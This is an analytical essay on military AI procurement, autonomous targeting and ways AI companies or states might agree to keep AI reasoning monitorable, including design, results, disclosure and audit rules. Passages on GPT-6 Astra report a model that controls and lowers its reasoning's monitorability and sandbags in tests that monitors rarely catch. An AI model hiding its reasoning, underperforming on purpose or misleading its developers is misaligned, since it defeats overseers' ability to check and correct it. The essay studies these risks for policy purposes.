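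Competition between suppliers gave the Pentagon much of its power. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. In 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January, Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join the department's AI platform, and in the same speech he ruled out models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

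OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has similar red lines but relies on contractual and technical safeguards instead of firm policy demands. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the agreed protections "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic. If OpenAI's safeguards work, part of the limit remains in place under the new supplier, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they work because the systems run on classified networks.

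Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the Pentagon threatened far more than that. Hegseth told Anthropic that unless it agreed by 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

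Other suppliers now face the same demand. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* tells contractors that the Pentagon may choose suppliers partly by how willing they are to support unrestricted lawful use. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary waivers. Many people see that as a response to Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A rule that applies to every supplier can stop them from undercutting each other on safety, but this one requires them all to give up their own limits.

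### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude it.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court, California | Blocks the wider ban while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to pause the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Rules the ban and the first designation unlawful |
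| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war. Their decision left the California injunction in place. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it.

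The September majority reached a different conclusion. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the two judges thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and that they rejected the free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. The different laws explain only part of the conflict, because the two courts also disagree about the constitutional question.

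On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before. Lin's decision and the designation under the other law both remain in effect. Retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, have filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the Pentagon does not have the full support of either the military profession or the rival companies.

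Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not preserve the limit on autonomous weapons. The courts can stop the government from punishing a company that refuses to drop the limit, but Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whichever supplier it likes, so it can still buy a comparable model from a company that agrees to sell without the limit. A limit set by suppliers would last only if every company with a good enough model insisted on it.

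The dispute is weaker evidence that the Pentagon wants weapons without human control. In April the Congressional Research Service noted that the department was not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon was fighting for the right to set the limit itself, and its existing limit, in Directive 3000.09, is loosely defined.

### Twenty seconds for each target

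Reports from Gaza describe a human check that was formally kept but became cursory. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups and at one point had marked up to 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had allowed such brief checks after reviewing a sample and finding that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

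The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The officers were anonymous, and the military has not published records showing how long its approvals took. The two accounts are also less contradictory than they seem, because an army can have a written rule requiring an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch very few mistakes. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly marked, and confirming that a target is male would catch only the women among them.

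The need for speed explains little of this. Many of the targets were at home, according to the investigation, and the officers were not racing an opposing system to make the same decision. A real check would have taken a lot of labour, but it was possible. Two hundred officers could have spent a full hour on each of the 37,000 names in about 23 eight-hour days. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have finished the whole list in about 206 hours. The officers described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, while the harm from careless approvals fell on Palestinian families.

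The American military has also used AI to help choose targets. It reportedly used Claude for target analysis and strike planning in the war with Iran, and it maintains that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That may well be true, but the Israeli officer also made the final decision, so a better test of human checks would be how long reviewers spend on each target, what evidence they see and how many targets they reject.

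### Jamming, and what rivals believe

In Ukraine, lost radio links have probably done more than the need for fast decisions to push drones towards autonomy. Both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots, so many newer drones can fly the last stretch by themselves after the pilot picks a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Taking the middle of each range, a force needs between six and seven drones per hit with full manual control and fewer than two with autonomous navigation.

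No army could easily give up such an advantage. But the pilot still chooses the target, so a human still approves the attack and only loses the chance to call it off. The harder case is when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, because the drone must then find and choose one by itself or return without attacking. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could already do this. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and even if it is true, it doesn't show how often Russian units let the drone choose its own targets.

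There is even less evidence about China. The Decoder reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military and found that it was testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Such requests don't show how many people must approve a strike.

Trump's June memorandum nevertheless states that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without naming a country or giving an example. Such beliefs matter even if they are false. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. An American officer who believes the memorandum has less reason to wait for approval, and a Chinese officer who reads Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment could reasonably believe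 the same of the United States.

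## What could competing AI companies agree on?

AI companies also act on what they believe about their rivals, but they can make agreements that hostile armies can't. Most of the leading ones operate under the same laws and could let in the same auditors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed when such cooperation is likely. In their model, two companies each decide whether to keep investing enough in safety, which could include keeping a checkability requirement. A company's payoff depends on both decisions:

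| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the limit | a | b |
| Company drops it | c | d |

If the company thinks its rival will keep the limit with probability p, it does better to keep it too when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Askell and colleagues draw five conditions for cooperation from this. It is more likely when companies trust each other (p is high), when both gain a lot from keeping the limit (a is high), when a company that keeps it alone loses little (b is not too low), when exploiting a careful rival brings little (c is low), and when everyone suffers if both drop it (d is low). As long as a is larger than c and d is larger than b, the least trust that is enough is

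p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Suppose a = 10, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 5. The table shows how much trust the company needs, and how that changes if one payoff improves by two points.

| Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| More to gain together (a = 12) | 43% |
| Less to gain by cheating (c = 6) | 43% |
| Less to lose by being alone (b = 4) | 33% |
| More to lose if both drop the limit (d = 3) | 33% |

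If c is larger than a, no amount of trust is enough for a single decision. Companies that face the same decision every quarter can still cooperate, because a cheat gives up the later benefits. Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for k quarters, and then both companies drop the limit for good. If a company values each quarter at δ times the one before, keeping the limit pays when

δ^k ≥ (c − a) / (c − d)

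With a = 10, c = 14, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, the agreement survives if rivals notice a breach within seven quarters. A company that expects the contest to end soon cares less about later quarters, so its δ is lower. At δ = 0.7, rivals have to notice within two quarters. Askell and colleagues likewise point out that very rapid progress makes the situation more like a one-time decision.

They also warn that real companies don't simply cooperate or defect. If an agreement is vague, nobody can say whether a company has broken it, so its rivals have no clear line to respond to. An agreement therefore needs a rule whose breach somebody would notice, and fairly soon. Researchers have proposed four kinds:

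| Rule on | What it forbids | Who could detect a breach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Building models that rely on latent reasoning | Anyone who can inspect the model's code | The savings from latent reasoning |
| Results | Using a model internally if it could do harm without a monitor catching it | Whoever runs or repeats the tests | Delay or retraining when a model fails |
| Disclosure | Keeping monitorability results secret | Anyone, if a figure is missing; an auditor, if it is false | Testing, and some loss of secrecy |
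| Comprehension | Continuing work that staff can't explain | Auditors inside the company | Staff time spent understanding the agents' work |

### A rule on design

An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. To reason at length, it has to write out intermediate steps and read them back, whereas a model with latent reasoning can continue without writing anything. A design rule could therefore limit how many layers a computation may pass through before the model has to produce text. If a model with 100 layers runs 25 of them four times and the rest once, each token passes through 175 layers. If the model can run its internal state through the whole stack 1,000 times before producing text, the number rises to 100,000.

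A limit of this kind is precise, and an auditor with access to the code could easily check it. It also applies before a company spends any money on training. But customers and rivals can't see how many layers a model runs, so without an auditor they depend on leaks.

The monitorability tax is what a company gives up by following the rule, and nobody knows how large it will become. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the kind of agreement needed depends on its size. If the tax is low, voluntary promises may be enough. If it is high, each company will fear that the others will cheat, and a government may have to impose the rule. Delaney, Guest and Araujo also asked some technical safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of AGI. The median guess was tenfold, but the answers varied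 enormously. One of the three thought that latent reasoning would probably win out if it were more than about three times as efficient. These are guesses from a small, informal sample, but they suggest that a voluntary design rule might hold now and fail later.

The industry already has a weak design rule. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading American AI companies founded to work on safety, published four norms on 27 January 2026. The Forum's issue brief recommends that developers:

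- develop tests of monitorability and report the results "as appropriate"
- avoid training a model's visible reasoning to look nice, all else equal
- prefer designs that need visible reasoning for long chains of thought, all else equal, until researchers can read a model's internal numbers equally well
- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and designs

The brief adds that other considerations may override several of these recommendations. The phrase "all else equal" leaves a big loophole, because a company considers latent reasoning when it expects a better or cheaper model, and then all else is not equal. Under the norm, the company should still count the loss of monitorability as a serious disadvantage, but the norm sets no threshold for how large an improvement would justify that loss.

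### Did OpenAI break the norm?

OpenAI tested the norm within eight months with GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on 3 September that part of the model's architecture used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. This technique, which Geiping and colleagues had tried on a small model, repeats a block of layers before the model produces each word. Safety researchers told Kahn that it might hasten the loss of people's ability to monitor how AI agents reason.

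Some critics accused OpenAI of crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, answered within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Several critics then softened their criticism, but still feared that OpenAI or a rival would increase the depth a little with each model.

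OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning, and it can control that reasoning much better. When researchers told the models to obey a constraint on their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. It released Astra anyway, partly because the model was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests.

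Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture, which Gizmodo took to mean recurrent depth. Critics doubt that this fully explains it, because monitorability fell faster than expected from earlier trends. Korbak was still investigating why Astra controls its reasoning so well. He had found that this ability grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

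So it is hard to say whether OpenAI kept the norms. It did publish detailed monitorability results, as the Forum recommends. Its use of recurrent depth goes against the preference for designs that need visible reasoning, but only slightly if Pachocki's figure is right, and a company can decide under the norm's wording that the benefits were worth it. A norm about what companies prefer also doesn't cover accidents. Anthropic has reported accidentally exposing visible reasoning to training pressure, which may have made its models better at controlling what they write.

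If OpenAI's explanation is right, a complete ban on recurrent depth would not have prevented most of Astra's decline in monitorability, because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, regardless of their design. A rule about model design would then prevent a sudden loss of monitorability but not a gradual one.

### A rule on results

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed a rule in 2026 that would cover both. Companies would use a model internally only if researchers had tried hard to bring out its ability to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, and the model had still failed. The monitor could use any technique the company used in practice, including methods for reading the model's internal numbers. Hubinger suggested that the companies start with a joint statement, perhaps with a call for legislation,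 rather than a full ban.

The rule is attractive because people who disagree about latent reasoning can all accept it. Some researchers expect better tools to make internal numbers as readable as text. Their models will pass if they are right and be blocked if they are wrong. A company whose model fails can either improve the monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor.

A researcher who favoured a design rule replied that this asks people to win the same argument with every new model, and at the worst possible time, when the company already has an expensive model and the staff who worked on it want to ship it. Those staff can dispute what counts as a fair attempt to bring out the model's abilities, or whether the tests resemble real use. They can also propose a small fix, such as a little extra training, instead of starting again.

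Suppose a design with latent reasoning would save a company $200 million over a model's life, and training the model costs $1 billion. Before training, giving up the design costs the company $200 million. After training, it costs at least $1 billion for a new training run, plus any losses from the delay. A manager who would have accepted a limit on latent reasoning before training may therefore oppose it afterwards, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

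Disputes about method make this worse. If one version of the test has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and the company tries five independent versions until one passes, the chance of a wrong pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The other objection was that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for. Visible reasoning can also reveal problems nobody thought to test for, so a model could still pass every test after losing much of what made it easy to monitor.

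Hubinger answered that evidence makes the argument easier to win. Once a company has clear results showing that a design is bad for monitoring, its safety staff can get the design out of the next model. Without such results, they are asking colleagues to give up an improvement because of a theory. The reply was that the evidence may come too late. A new design might not make today's model much harder to monitor but might speed up the decline in monitorability from one model to the next. People would need several generations of models to notice, and by then the company would have built its whole research programme around the design.

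Hubinger and his critic each seem right about a different part of the problem. Hubinger's rule is the only one of the four that would directly catch a gradual decline. His critic is more convincing about what happens inside a company in the week before a launch, and the results for Astra show how much there would be to argue about. When OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage the company's systems, a strict monitor that saw its reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. When OpenAI told it to do badly on purpose in a software test and hide this, the first layer of the company's regular monitoring caught 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Whether Astra would have passed therefore depends on whether deliberate underperformance counts as sabotage and which monitor the company may use.

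OpenAI has made a promise that resembles a results rule. It "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI doesn't say how it would define the limit. Without a number, rivals can't tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise, and OpenAI's safety staff will have trouble enforcing it.

Companies could adopt both rules, as Hubinger's critic suggested. A ban on the most opaque designs would apply before training, and the results rule would cover cases where humans lose the ability to check an AI's strategies for other reasons.

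### A rule on disclosure

Companies could also promise only to report how monitorable their models are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, recommends reporting four indicators. Naturalness is roughly whether the model's reasoning reads like ordinary language, and faithfulness is whether it reflects what really produced the answer. Detection is how well a monitor spots misbehaviour, and uplift is how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning. The paper also recommends that developers give outside researchers access to the reasoning.

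According to the paper, none of the three companies it covered (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. This is fairly encouraging, since no company can argue that an indicator is impossible to publish when a competitor has already published it.

Disclosure is a small burden and leaves companies free to build what they like. Anyone can see that a figure is missing, and rivals would see a decline in a series of figures within one model generation. They would also learn more about how well a company can monitor its systems than about how capable those systems are, which is probably safer to reveal in a race.

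However, a company can choose flattering conditions. Astra looks much worse than Sol when both run at medium effort, because Astra then writes much less. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. Both comparisons are fair, but a company free to choose between them each time could hide a decline, so the agreement would have to fix the conditions in advance.

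The model may also distort the figures. In a test, OpenAI asked Astra to be either more monitorable or less monitorable, and found that it could lower its monitorability score but apparently not raise it. A misaligned model might use that ability to mislead its developers about how well they can monitor it.

The Forum doesn't recommend publishing the reasoning itself. If customers and critics could read it, a company would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which would make the text less useful to a monitor. Giving access to a few outside researchers instead avoids most of this pressure.

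Disclosure is the easiest rule to agree on because it forbids so little. A company can report a steep decline and release the model the same day, as OpenAI did with Astra. Disclosure restrains the company only if customers, regulators or rivals respond to the figures.

### A rule on what staff understand

Rules on design, results and disclosure all protect a monitor's ability to follow what an AI system is doing, but the monitor is usually another AI model. A company could therefore obey all three kinds of rule without any person understanding any of the system's plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule that tests people's understanding instead.

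An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible then explain it without help from AI, as in an oral exam for a doctorate. They have to know thoroughly how they designed it, how it behaves and how they did the work, and have a good grasp of the main findings. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that well.

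If they fail, they stop work on that piece, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until they can explain it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw the unit's earlier releases.

Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers to show why this might be necessary. One of them, Daniel Selsam, wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was rising while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comments are an imperfect measure of review, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies' private work.

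They expect sampling to keep the burden modest. If staff could not explain a share f of their work, an auditor who examined n random pieces would find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 20 audits, the chance of finding any work that staff don't understand is 88% if they don't understand a tenth of it, but only 18% if they don't understand a hundredth. The audits would probably detect a general loss of understanding but miss a single dangerous change. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose important pieces of work, which would improve the chance of finding the gaps that matter most.

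The audits would take little time. If each one occupied five people for four hours, 20 audits would use 400 hours, or less than 0.1% of the time that 1,000 employees work in a quarter. Preparing for them would take much longer. In Anthropic's engineering and research departments, one employee's agents write more each week than ten people could read, and because staff don't know which piece the auditor will pick, they would have to understand everything they accept. Bodkin and colleagues would presumably see that requirement as the purpose of the rule, but it also makes the rule the most burdensome of the four for a company that adopts it alone.

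A company could pass an audit without the understanding that the rule is meant to ensure. If staff learn of the audit a week ahead, they can have an AI system teach them what they approved a month ago. They would then understand the work, but too late to refuse it. Short notice would help. Bodkin and colleagues also accept a team in which each member understands a different part, as long as the team covers all the important aspects. That is realistic for large projects, but such a team can miss a problem that arises only when the parts work together.

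These audits are still the most relevant of the four rules to a checkability requirement, because only they would expose rubber-stamping. They test understanding after the work is done and don't replace approval beforehand. But someone who expects to explain a plan to an auditor has a good reason to read it before approving it.

### How an agreement could backfire

A rule that preserves visible reasoning for a few years and then collapses might leave the world worse off than no rule. A co-author of the *Policy Options* report raised this danger in 2025. While the rule held, companies would accumulate computing power they could not use on latent reasoning. If the rule broke, they would all apply that power to the newly allowed designs at once, and capabilities could jump.

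If the median guess of a tenfold gain is right and the gain is spread over four years, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and safety researchers could study each generation of models as it came out. If companies instead held back for four years and then stopped holding back, most of the gain could arrive within months, in models that nobody had learned to monitor.

The same author was undecided about whether this outweighs the benefits. A few more years of readable reasoning would let researchers learn how AI systems think and use relatively well-understood models for dangerous or important work. The jump would also be smaller than the illustration suggests, since companies would still need time to make an unfamiliar design work at full scale. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers develop ways to monitor and control the next kinds of architecture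 in case the existing ones disappear. If the agreement also allowed small experimental models with latent reasoning, those researchers could practise on them.

Some people at OpenAI object to relying on visible reasoning at all. Joshua Achiam called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and thought companies should not coordinate around something so brittle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful method will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early when there is no replacement. Shavit has the better argument about what to do now. Achiam's worry applies more to how companies might treat an agreement to protect visible reasoning, which could lead them to believe they had solved the problem of oversight.

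The backfire argument is strongest against a temporary ban that ends on a fixed date or collapses without warning. It is weaker against the Forum's version, which expires when researchers can read a model's internal numbers as well as its text. It hardly applies to disclosure or comprehension audits, because they don't hold back any technology that companies could suddenly release.

### Would the agreement be legal?

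Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on safety and still compete on everything else. They also distinguish a price war, which hurts companies but benefits their customers, from a race to the bottom on safety, which hurts both. A court might accept this distinction in theory and still object to a particular agreement.

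In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule by the National Society of Professional Engineers that banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe structures. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would reject the same kind of argument from AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous. If the companies lost a private lawsuit, they would have to pay three times the harm the plaintiff suffered.

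Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to ban latent reasoning would aim to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement made the air dirtier. But both are promises between competitors not to use something that might give one of them an advantage.

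A joint pause carries the most antitrust risk because it directly limits what customers can buy. A design rule comes next, since it may keep cheaper models off the market. A results rule looks more like an ordinary safety standard, and American courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. Disclosure and comprehension audits carry the least risk, as long as companies don't use them to share prices or launch plans. Each company can also legally adopt and announce any of these rules by itself, but it would then have no promise from its rivals to do the same.

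If a law requires every company to make sure humans can check its AI's strategies, the companies don't need an agreement, and American law protects their right to lobby for such a law together. Another route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

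Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity.

Official backing also makes an agreement more likely to work. Askell and colleagues compare two American industries that regulated themselves. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had no strong way to punish members, and a study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members improved more slowly than other firms. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has done better. One likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose penalties. Nuclear companies also knew that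 they had an unusually large amount to lose from each other's accidents, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

### What six companies have promised the White House

The main agreement with government backing is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The White House now names xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

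The accord asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a review by its board. It originally set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the companies accepted at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December:

| By | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
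| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to judge whether it is keeping the accord |

The controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

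None of these commitments requires a person to approve, read or understand an AI system's plan. A company could meet the requirement for controls entirely with automated monitors that keep its agents out of systems where they don't belong. People on the internal team and at the auditor would look for danger, but they wouldn't have to examine how the company's other employees check their agents' work. The accord also contains no rule on latent reasoning and no limit on speed, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race.

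The accord is fairly safe under antitrust law because it has no such limits, and hiring an auditor doesn't restrict what a company sells. The companies also have some practical protection from federal enforcers, since Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is one of the two federal antitrust agencies, is a vice chair of the task force. But state governments and private parties could still sue if the companies added a joint restriction on their own.

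The auditors could provide some of the trust that Askell and colleagues consider necessary, especially if they reported whether people still review what agents do. As Stan notes, however, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December will have kept its promise even if no report appears for two years. In the earlier example, with a quarterly discount factor of 0.7, an agreement could survive only if breaches were detected within six months.

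The US government is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, companies could most easily introduce a rule that humans must be able to check AI strategies through the minimum standards due on 31 January. But these standards are internal, so a company that included the rule couldn't be sure that the other five had too.

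## Could rival states hold each other to the limit?

A federal law could bind all six American companies, but not their competitors in China. Governments also compete for industry and military power, so the pressure that leads a company to drop human checks could lead a government to stop requiring them.

### Do countries weaken their rules to keep industry?

The classic worry is that if one country makes factories pay to limit their pollution, some will move to a country that doesn't, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. Each government then has a reason to set weaker rules than it would if factories couldn't move. If they all do so, no country attracts more factories than before, and everyone breathes dirtier air.

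Economists have found good evidence that strict rules drive some industry away. Michael Greenstone compared American counties that had to meet tough standards under the Clean Air Act with counties that didn't. Over 15 years, the tightly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, which fits the argument.

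There is much less evidence that governments respond by weakening their rules. David Konisky studied how American states enforced federal pollution laws and found that both stricter and laxer enforcement spread between competing states. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mainly because regulation got stricter. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because people who live near a factory notice the smoke and can vote, whereas the harm from an unchecked AI plan may come years later or fall on another country.

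Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Carmakers met the standards to keep their Californian customers, and other states then copied them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two. After the EU decided to require USB-C ports, Apple put them on iPhones everywhere. But when EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, it allowed them in Europe but not in the United States, because software is easy to vary by country.

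A rule on how companies design AI models would probably spread beyond Europe, as the port did. Suppose Europe banned latent reasoning, and a company could save $200 million by using it elsewhere but would have to spend $1 billion training a second model. The company would do better to sell the European design everywhere. Human approval is more like the app stores, since a company can require it in Europe and switch it off elsewhere. The EU has also postponed its own oversight rules, and its AI Act exempts military systems, so the Brussels effect would hardly reach the uses over which states compete hardest.

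### What Washington and Beijing say

The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. But its conduct has not always fit this position. It has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and it negotiated the White House accord, though the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down.

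Chinese official publications have recently put more emphasis on the danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, and American officials may dismiss it as an attempt to slow them down. But the party would have little reason to print such a warning in Qiushi if its leaders thought the idea absurd.

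Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think American technology companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat. However, a secret programme would not show up in public behaviour, and Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues also point out that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

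### When restraint serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show that there are exceptions to the usual argument against a moratorium on superintelligence, which is that each state would do better to keep racing whatever its rival did. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but readers can check the mathematics.

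Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. With s as a state's own safety level and r as its rival's, the state can expect

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)·C] + P(lose) × [r·(1 − W) − (1 − r)·C]

A safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, so a safe defeat is worth nothing when W = 1. C is the harm both states suffer if either loses control.

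Equally capable states that make the same choice each win half the time. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ stands for technological uncertainty. At σ = 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. With W = 1, the formulas give these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
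|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. When C is 5, each state does best to copy the other. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, because a pause lasts only if each state expects the other to keep it. When C is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races. The first change comes when C is about 1.6 and the second when it is about 8.9. A joint pause therefore becomes stable once governments think the drop from defeat to losing control is at least about 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat.

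The general condition for answering a pause with a pause is

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

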